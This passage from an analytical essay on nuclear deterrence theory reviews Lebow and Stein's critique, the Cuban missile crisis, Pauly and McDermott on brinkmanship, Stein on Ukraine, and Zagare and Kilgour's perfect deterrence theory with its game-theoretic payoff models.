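Lebow and Stein argued that case studies contradict all of these assumptions. Relatively few leaders gamble for gain, and leaders sometimes calculate as the theory expects but do something it does not predict. They concluded that these theories were about "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments".

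Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, who defended the theory, made two main objections. One was that studying only failures biases the results. If eight out of ten failures involved a desperate challenger, but so did forty out of fifty successes, then desperation makes no difference, though someone who looked only at the failures would probably conclude that it defeats deterrence. Lebow conceded that explanations drawn from failures alone could only be tentative, but replied that nobody could assemble a proper sample of successes, since a deterrent that works perfectly may leave no evidence. This is a good reason to distrust estimates of how often deterrence works, but it does not make a sample of failures any more informative about causes.

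Achen and Snidal also objected that the theory predicts behaviour and does not claim to describe how leaders think. Lebow and Stein traced this argument to the economist Milton Friedman. They answered that a theorist who may choose a leader's goals and beliefs after the event can make almost any decision look rational. Their example was Egypt's war minister, who estimated in May 1967 that his forces could handle an intervention by the American Sixth Fleet. The question is whether this was a pathological case outside the theory's scope or the kind of miscalculation that regularly defeats deterrence. Lebow and Stein's answer is persuasive for policy, because a government deciding whether to issue a threat needs to know what its particular adversary believes, which it cannot learn from a theory's good average record of prediction.

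In 1984 Paul Huth and Bruce Russett identified 54 attempts between 1900 and 1980 to protect another state from an imminent attack, and counted 31 as successful. In 1990 Lebow and Stein reviewed the same cases and accepted only about ten as genuine examples. In most of the others, they saw no good evidence that one side had intended to attack or that the other had tried to deter it. Huth and Russett defended their data and their rules for identifying cases.

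The disagreement was about what should count as a success, so more cases would not have settled it. If a state threatens a neighbour and then does nothing, it may have been deterred or bluffing. Participants' memories are not reliable evidence either. President Harry Truman claimed to have forced the Soviet Union out of Iran in 1946, but Lebow and Stein note that no record of a nuclear threat has been found.

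Jervis also contributed to the symposium, and Lebow and Stein cited his article on when deterrence provokes the use of force. He shared their view that theorists had neglected perception, but he still thought that fear of nuclear war had made leaders more careful.

### The Cuban missile crisis

Lebow and Stein reached a similar view of nuclear weapons through their work on the Cuban missile crisis. They distinguished the strategy of deterrence, in which leaders try to manipulate the risk of war for political ends, from the reality of deterrence, which is both sides' knowledge that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe. They argued that the strategy helped cause the crisis and that this shared knowledge helped end it.

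In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States knew it was well ahead in nuclear weapons. Kennedy hoped that this would restrain Khrushchev, who had been issuing ultimatums over Berlin. Kennedy also went ahead with placing Jupiter missiles in Turkey because he feared that cancelling them would look weak, although some of his officials thought them obsolescent and provocative. Lebow and Stein argue that such measures led Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba by convincing him that he had to protect both the island and the Soviet Union. They also hold Khrushchev partly responsible, because his own nuclear threats and false claims of superiority had prompted Kennedy to speed up the American build-up.

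Much of the evidence comes from Soviet officials speaking 25 years later. At a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in October 1987, three of them said that Khrushchev had wanted to prevent an invasion of Cuba, reduce Soviet nuclear inferiority and gain equal standing with the United States. They disagreed about which aim mattered most. Fedor Burlatsky, a former speechwriter, recalled Khrushchev complaining about the missiles in Turkey. None of the three mentioned Gilpatric's speech. There is strong evidence that American pressure in general alarmed Moscow, but the effect of the speech itself is Lebow's inference.

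Kennedy then warned publicly that he would not tolerate Soviet missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev had already decided to send them, and the warning did not deter him. It also made accepting the missiles much harder for Kennedy once American intelligence had found them.

Lebow and Stein found that neither leader paid much attention to the nuclear balance during the crisis. The United States had about 3,500 strategic weapons, and the CIA thought the Soviet Union could attack with 350 at most. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara remembered an estimate that thirty might get through in retaliation, and believed no president would accept even that. Khrushchev worried most that Kennedy would be pushed into invading Cuba and that fighting between American and Soviet troops there would spread. Kennedy feared a similar chain of events. Lebow and Stein describe this fear as strong but diffuse, and they found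 no sign that either man had worked through how a war might unfold. Leaders in that state of mind are not comparing a probability with their critical risk, though they may still act as if the danger has become too great.

This evidence weakens Schelling's advice more than his explanation. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions because they were afraid of losing control, which is how a threat that leaves something to chance is supposed to work. Jervis noted that the US Navy's unauthorized harassment of Soviet submarines probably helped convince Moscow that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue. Lebow and Stein would attribute the concessions to a fear that existed regardless of what either side threatened. But they also write that Khrushchev gave in under American military pressure, so the strategy seems to have helped to end the crisis as well as to start it.

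The other superpower crisis they studied supports their argument better. In October 1973, with Israel advancing despite a ceasefire, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told Washington that he might intervene alone to help Egypt. The United States put its forces on alert worldwide. The alert deterred nothing, because Brezhnev had no intention of sending troops. He already feared a clash with the Israelis that might escalate, and the alert left Soviet leaders angry and puzzled.

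Lebow and Stein also compared the nuclear balance from 1947 to 1985 with Soviet assertiveness, which they measured by asking scholars and former officials to rank a list of Soviet challenges. The two highest peaks in assertiveness, around 1950 and 1960, came when the United States was far ahead. This counts against the view that superiority restrains an opponent, but it is weak evidence that superiority provokes one, because there were only three peaks and the United States often armed in response to Soviet challenges.

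### Choice after chance

Pauly and McDermott argued in a 2023 article that if leaders' judgement fails under stress, stress might itself be the source of risk that brinkmanship needs. They thought Schelling had been wrong to look for the danger outside the leader's control because, barring a doomsday machine, someone still has to decide to start a nuclear war. Both sides know that this decision could be irrational, so a threat can frighten its target even though the person making it keeps the power to choose.

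They described three mechanisms, the first of which is accidents. During the Cuban crisis an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because standard alert procedures required it. Leaders would still have had to decide how to respond to an accidental collision or shot, so Pauly and McDermott replace Schelling's smooth slope with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on a lower ledge and can then climb back or go further down.

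The second mechanism is self-control. A leader may panic, want revenge or misread a false alarm. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more cautious, so two leaders can react to the same provocation in opposite ways. The third mechanism is control of others. A commander with delegated authority may act without permission, or a limited strike may cross a line the attacker did not know about and leave the next decision to the enemy.

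This turns Lebow and Stein's critique into an extension of Schelling's theory. But the emotions that make a threat believable also make the target's reaction harder to predict, and Pauly and McDermott conclude that crises are even less stable than Schelling thought. They recommend that no leader should have sole authority to launch, and that states should give up plans to launch on warning of an attack.

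Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023) debated the article in a roundtable, *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*. Marika Landau-Wells pointed out that coercion depends on what the target believes, so an unstable leader gains no leverage if the other side doesn't notice the instability. She also doubted that limited nuclear war belonged in the theory. A state that has already used a nuclear weapon presumably thought all-out retaliation very unlikely, so the threat of it has already failed.

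Joshua Rovner based his criticism on a finding by Jervis that the authors accept, that leaders overestimate how united and disciplined their opponents are. Such leaders will mistake an accident for a deliberate act and will be hard to persuade that the other side is losing control. A leader who seems mad has a further problem, because his opponent has no reason to trust him to stop once it gives in. Rovner found few cases in which threats of this kind had worked. He suggested that they might neither coerce opponents nor lead to escalation, because the special fear of nuclear weapons holds everyone back.

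Pauly and McDermott agreed in principle that such threats could fail for many reasons, but thought the net effect was still unclear. Rovner's objection is harder to answer. Pauly and McDermott's mechanisms give a target good reasons to be afraid, but to show that this fear produces concessions, they would need cases in which a target gave way because it doubted its opponent's self-control.

### The war in Ukraine

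When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin threatened any country that interfered with consequences "such as they have never seen in their history" and ordered a vaguely described nuclear alert. Stein (2023), in *Escalation Management in Ukraine*, judged this only a weak approximation of Schelling's threat, which gets its force from what leaders do. The alert amounted to extra staff in command centres, and Putin took no nuclear weapons out of storage and gave up no control over them.

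President Joe Biden wanted to help Ukraine defend itself without a war between NATO and Russia. His administration took a small step, waited to see how Moscow reacted, and then took another. Stein calls this "learning by doing". She concludes that Russia's threats did not stop the United States from expanding its military aid but did limit what it sent and how quickly.

The second half of that conclusion rests on a counterfactual, as Stein acknowledges. Nobody knows which weapons Washington would have sent if Putin had made no threats. She relied on conversations with officials, who told her that restraint was important because Russia was a large nuclear power. But Russia would have been one even if Putin had kept quiet. In the terms she and Lebow used for Cuba, the reality of deterrence may have caused the restraint that she attributes to the strategy. Limited stocks and the time needed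 to train Ukrainian crews could also have slowed deliveries.

Stein argues more generally that leaders may not know their own preferences until they act, which is a problem for any theory based on resolve. Putin himself may therefore not have known what would make him escalate. If leaders discover their critical risk only during a crisis, opponents cannot base decisions on it beforehand. Stein also warns that a run of safe steps could make Washington overconfident about the next one.

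In November 2024 Washington took another such step, allowing Ukraine to fire American ATACMS missiles into Russia after long refusing. Moscow loosened the conditions for nuclear use in its published doctrine and fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The episode fits Stein's finding that the threats delayed American help without preventing it, but it cannot show how close Washington came to a line Putin would have enforced.

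## Zagare and Kilgour: deterrence without threats left to chance

In Pauly and McDermott's account, leaders keep control of their weapons but might use them irrationally. The political scientist Frank Zagare and the mathematician Marc Kilgour had earlier tried to explain deterrence without relying on irrational leaders or accidents. They kept the assumption of rational choice that Lebow and Stein attacked, and complained that other theorists had applied it only when it suited them.

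Zagare and Kilgour begin their critique with Chicken, where a rational defender would concede if attacked. The challenger can work this out in advance by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last decision back to the first. Deterrence between two nuclear powers should therefore always fail, which is awkward for a theory meant to explain peace.

Zagare argues in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that theorists avoided this result by making two incompatible assumptions, that the challenger is rational enough to fear retaliation and that the defender is irrational enough to carry it out. Bernard Brodie wrote in 1959 that an enemy "must expect us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us". Christopher Achen, who later defended rational deterrence theory against Lebow and Stein, observed in 1987 that the theory "necessarily assumes that nations are not always self-interestedly rational".

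Zagare and Kilgour's remedy was subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten refined in 1975. It requires a strategy to be rational at every decision point, including points the players never reach. When deterrence works, the defender never reaches the decision to retaliate, but a threat to retaliate still fails the test if the defender would prefer to concede once challenged. The charge of inconsistency is therefore fair against anyone who relies on deliberate, suicidal retaliation. But Schelling had seen the same problem and tried to avoid it with his threat that leaves something to chance.

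### Powell's two models

Robert Powell built a formal model of brinkmanship that meets Selten's requirement, as Zagare acknowledges in a note. Such models include a player called Nature, which moves at random and has no preferences. A state that wants to press on takes a dangerous step, and Nature then starts the war with some fixed probability or lets the crisis continue. In *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, a chapter from his 1990 book, Powell (2009) explains that threats to take such steps can be quite credible because no state threatens the disaster itself.

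The political scientist Stephen Walt (1999), usually a critic of such work, credits Powell with using the model to show that, contrary to a common belief, the more resolute state may not always prevail in these contests. If each side is unsure of the other's resolve, the more resolute one may back down because it overestimates its opponent's.

Powell held that under mutual vulnerability no state can credibly threaten to launch a massive nuclear attack on purpose. He described Schelling's idea as "a way around" this credibility problem.

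Powell (1989), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, modelled an alternative to threats left to chance, in which states deliberately inflict limited damage to make the threat of further damage more credible. A government that would not destroy Moscow over Berlin might destroy a single base, since the Soviets would still have their cities to lose. His model suggests that states prefer smaller, less destructive strikes. This makes the first strike easier to believe, but Nitze's objection to Schelling's Berlin memorandum also applies here, because the strategy works only if both sides stay restrained after the first nuclear explosion.

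Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, object that theorists never specified how a crisis would get out of control. They add that the superpowers' extreme caution in their worst crises is evidence against the idea of a competition in risk-taking. The first objection was fairer in 1960 than it is now, after decades of research on accidents and nuclear command. The second assumes that brinkmanship requires bold governments, the same misunderstanding that Powell found in Betts and Trachtenberg.

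### Threats that a player would carry out

*Perfect Deterrence* (2000) replaces Nature with three assumptions. Only the players can carry out a threat. They will do so only if they prefer it to the alternative when the time comes. Some players may prefer conflict to conceding, which Chicken rules out.

In this theory, a threat is credible if the threatener would prefer to carry it out, and capable if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than under the status quo. Kilgour and Zagare illustrate the difference with the German invasion of Belgium in 1914. Belgium's threat to resist was not capable, because Germany preferred to invade whether or not the Belgians fought. Britain's threat to defend Belgium may have been capable, but the German chancellor did not believe Britain would fight.

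The Unilateral Deterrence Game has a satisfied Defender and a Challenger who wants change. Challenger first decides whether to make a demand. If it does, Defender concedes or resists. If Defender resists, Challenger either backs down or holds firm, which leads to conflict. Zagare solves the game with two sets of payoffs. Payoffs are ranked from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with Challenger's listed first.

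| Outcome | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Status Quo | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Defender Concedes | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Challenger Defeated | 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Conflict | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |

In the first version, Challenger's last choice is between backing down, which gives it 2, and conflict, which gives it 1, so it would back down. Defender would therefore resist, because resisting gives it 3 and conceding gives it 2. Challenger would get 2 by making a demand and 3 by leaving things alone, so it makes no demand. Deterrence succeeds even though neither side would be willing to fight.

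In the second version, Challenger prefers conflict to a humiliating retreat and would hold firm. Defender would now get 1 by resisting and 2 by conceding, so it concedes. Challenger makes its demand and gets 4. Deterrence fails, although Defender's payoffs are the same as before. Zagare concludes that scholars who examine only the defender's threat will misunderstand why deterrence fails, and cites Lebow's four conditions for an effective commitment as typical of this approach.

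Whether deterrence succeeds in the first version depends heavily on who moves last. Suppose Defender has one more chance to concede after Challenger holds firm, with the same payoffs as if it had conceded earlier. Defender would concede, because its payoff would be 2 rather than 1. Challenger, expecting this, would hold firm, and the demand would succeed. Zagare (2013), in *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*, accepts that games with different rules can have different outcomes even when the players want the same things. But no rule decides which government gets the last chance to back down in a real crisis. Schelling's driver locks his steering wheel to leave that chance to the other driver.

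### The chance that the defender would fight

Challengers usually don't know whether a defender would fight. Take a challenger that is ready to hold firm and values winning at 10, the status quo at 6 and conflict at 0. If *q* is its estimate of the probability that the defender would fight, making a demand is worth

10(1 − *q*) + 0*q*.

This is no better than the status quo once *q* reaches 0.4. In general, the challenger is deterred if

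*q* ≥ (win − status quo)/(win − conflict).

The formula shows why Zagare and Kilgour emphasize satisfaction with the status quo. If the challenger values the status quo at 9.5 instead of 6, a 5% chance of resistance is enough to deter it. Jervis remarked that theories based on the balance of power could not explain why the United States had not conquered Canada in the past hundred years. Zagare and Kilgour would answer that Washington has had little to gain by changing the border.

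If winning is worth 1, the status quo 0 and conflict −X, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + X), the same formula Schelling derived for the minimum risk that makes a threat effective. But Schelling's probability concerns how events will turn out, which neither side knows, while Zagare and Kilgour's concerns the defender's preferences, which the defender already knows.

If a spy brings the challenger reliable proof that the defender would concede, *q* drops to zero and deterrence fails in Zagare and Kilgour's model. The risk Schelling describes remains, because a government that would never choose war can still lose control of a crisis. The two theories also imply different ways to strengthen a threat. Moving troops can help in Schelling's theory simply by making an accident more likely, but in Zagare and Kilgour's it helps only if it persuades the challenger that the defender would fight. It therefore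 has to be a move that an unwilling defender would hesitate to make.

### Why more destructive weapons may not help

A more destructive war lowers the threshold. If the value of conflict to the challenger falls from 0 to −30, the threshold drops from 40% to 4/40, or 10%. But the defender would suffer more too, and some defenders who would have fought a milder war will now prefer to concede. Suppose the challenger's estimate of the probability that the defender would fight drops from 50% to 5%. The challenger was deterred before, because 50% was above the old threshold of 40%, but it is not deterred now, because 5% is below the new threshold of 10%.

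Zagare identifies two thresholds in the cost of war. Below the lower one, the challenger prefers fighting to the status quo, so deterrence cannot work. Once the cost is above the higher one, raising it further does not make deterrence more likely to succeed. He therefore favours minimum deterrence, which means keeping a force that can hurt an opponent enough to deter it but is not so destructive that nobody believes it would be used. He also supports significant arms reductions and opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, but Kenneth Waltz argued in 2012 that an Iranian bomb would make all-out war between Iran and Israel almost impossible.

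How far these conclusions hold depends on whether the defender's credibility falls faster than the threshold, which cannot be determined from the theory alone. Zagare thinks allies become harder to protect as war becomes more destructive. This is plausible because a defender is more likely to prefer conceding when the territory at stake is not its own. The French doubts that Schelling reported in 1966 reflected a similar worry.

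The contrast with older theorists is weaker than Zagare suggests. He writes that most of them favoured an "overkill capability", but Jervis wrote two books against the idea that larger arsenals bring political advantage. The theory's supporters also don't always reach the same policy conclusions. Zagare reports that Stephen Quackenbush, a political scientist who has done much to test and apply the theory, used it to argue that national missile defence can make deterrence more stable. Zagare thought an American system would probably undermine stability in the long run if it antagonized Russia or China. He explains that the theory's advice varies with circumstances. That is reasonable, but it means much of the advice depends on judgements made before anyone solves a game.

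### Limited conflict and the Cuban crisis

Zagare and Kilgour studied escalation by adding a second level of conflict. In their Asymmetric Escalation Game, a defender facing a demand can concede, respond in kind or escalate. The challenger then decides whether to escalate, and a defender that has only responded in kind can match the escalation. Kilgour and Zagare found that limited conflict never occurs if both sides know each other's preferences and each would rather keep the status quo than fight, even at the lower level. Either the challenger makes no demand or the defender concedes at once.

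Limited conflict becomes possible when the challenger is unsure what the defender would do. The challenger makes a demand because it thinks the defender will very probably concede, but the defender resists. If the challenger now expects the defender to match any further escalation, it stops there and the conflict stays limited. If it escalates because it wrongly expects the defender to retreat, the result is all-out war. Zagare puts the First World War in this second category.

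He puts the Cuban missile crisis in the first. On his reading, the two sides compromised because Khrushchev came to believe, even before Kennedy announced the blockade, that the United States would remove the missiles by force if necessary. This is a good case for the theory because the threat was not suicidal in itself. Kennedy could well have preferred a conventional attack on Cuba to leaving the missiles there.

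But Lebow and Stein found that Khrushchev also feared that fighting in Cuba would spread. Zagare's explanation can hardly account for this fear, because all-out war occurs in his game only if both sides choose to escalate. The game also doesn't explain the terms of the settlement. It treats limited conflict as a single outcome, whose value to each side already includes the various ways it might end. It therefore doesn't separately represent the American promise to withdraw missiles from Turkey, which was an important part of how the crisis ended.

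### The tests

The most direct test comes from Quackenbush's 2011 book *Understanding General Deterrence*. According to Zagare, Quackenbush identified pairs of states with a realistic opportunity for conflict, constructed measures of each side's preferences, and compared the outcomes the games predicted with what happened. Because he did not start with crises, he could include cases in which neither state challenged the other, which avoids one of the faults that Achen and Snidal found in Lebow and Stein's work. Quackenbush concluded that the record generally supported the theory. However, the result depends on his measures of preferences, and nobody can directly observe whether a government would have preferred war to conceding.

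In 2003, Paul Senese and Quackenbush had tested Zagare and Kilgour's narrower prediction that deterrence is more stable when only one side wants to change the status quo. They reasoned that an imposed settlement leaves one dissatisfied state, while a negotiated one may leave two. They examined 2,536 settlements of interstate conflicts between 1816 and 1992 and found that peace lasted longer after imposed settlements. The result held when they controlled for relative power, shifts in power and whether the conflict had ended decisively. This is the strongest statistical evidence for the theory, but it is indirect because they inferred dissatisfaction from the type of settlement, and a negotiated peace might equally leave both sides content.

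Quackenbush took part in both studies and is a committed supporter of perfect deterrence theory. In his review article *Deterrence theory* (2011), he judged it the most appropriate basis for further work in the field. The findings would be more convincing if scholars without a stake in the theory had repeated them with their own measures, though his involvement does not discredit them.

In a 1988 study of attempts to protect other states, Paul Huth found that defenders did better when they were firm but flexible and matched the opponent's military moves without exceeding them. Vesna Danilovic found in 2002 that a major power's interests in the region predicted success far better than coercive bargaining tactics did. Zagare takes both findings as support for conditional cooperation, in which a state offers to cooperate if its opponent does and threatens not to if it doesn't. Huth's results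 are open to some of the doubts that Lebow and Stein raised about the cases he had collected with Russett.

These studies weaken the case for locking the steering wheel. Zagare also cites Richard Betts, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, along with Huth's later review of the research, for the view that leaders seldom use such tactics. The studies count for less against the threat that leaves something to chance, because a leader can raise a shared risk while remaining free to retreat. The leader may do so by matching an opponent's deployments, which Huth would count as reciprocity. Danilovic's finding fits brinkmanship theory quite well, since a state with more at stake should tolerate a higher risk.

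Zagare finds further support in Snyder and Diesing's 1977 collection of crises. In some, the two sides had the preferences of Chicken. Others resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side would rather fight than yield alone, so both have credible threats. On Zagare's reading, deterrence was likely to succeed in the Prisoner's Dilemma crises and unlikely to succeed in the Chicken ones. Fred Lawson, a critic of the theory, had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same book. They disagree partly about whether a compromise between two states with credible threats counts as successful deterrence. Zagare treats mutual cooperation and mutual deterrence as the same thing.

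### How much the theory adds

Walt doubted that this modeling had produced anything new. He was criticizing a 1991 article by Kilgour and Zagare, published nine years before their book. The article found that states are easier to deter when they value the status quo more and when war would harm them more, and it recommended survivable forces able to inflict unacceptable damage. Walt wrote that they had "reinvented the central elements of deterrence theory without improving on it". Zagare replied that their theory, unlike the classical one, lets the credibility of threats, the harm from war and each state's satisfaction vary.

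Walt was right about those findings. Some of the later results are less obvious, especially that a change in the challenger's preferences alone can make deterrence fail and that a limited conflict may depend on the challenger being surprised. A more serious problem is that games with uncertainty often have several solutions, and logic alone cannot determine which will occur. Walt raised this as a general problem with formal theory, and Zagare accepts that his own models usually have both peaceful solutions and others that can lead to war. This weakens his claim that the theory is easier to test than its rivals, because neither peace nor war can refute it if the same conditions permit both.

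Another objection, in line with Powell's view of deliberate attacks, is that few leaders would prefer nuclear war to conceding, particularly over an ally's territory. Zagare and Kilgour can answer that even a small chance that the defender would fight can deter a challenger. If the challenger values winning at 10, the status quo at 6 and nuclear war at −990, the threshold is 4/1,000, or 0.4%.

They still have to explain what kind of leader that 0.4% represents. Zagare's definition of rationality requires only that people act in ways they believe will serve their goals, which may be emotional or even disastrous. A president who would destroy an enemy out of revenge therefore counts as rational. This makes the theory consistent, but it reclassifies as a preference much of what Brodie had called irrationality. It also makes the theory hard to tell apart from Schelling's in a nuclear crisis,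 because a challenger will be equally cautious whether it fears a 0.4% chance of a vengeful president or a 0.4% chance of an accident. Historians would need evidence of which danger the challenger's leaders feared, and Khrushchev seems to have worried both that Kennedy would attack and that neither of them could stop what followed.
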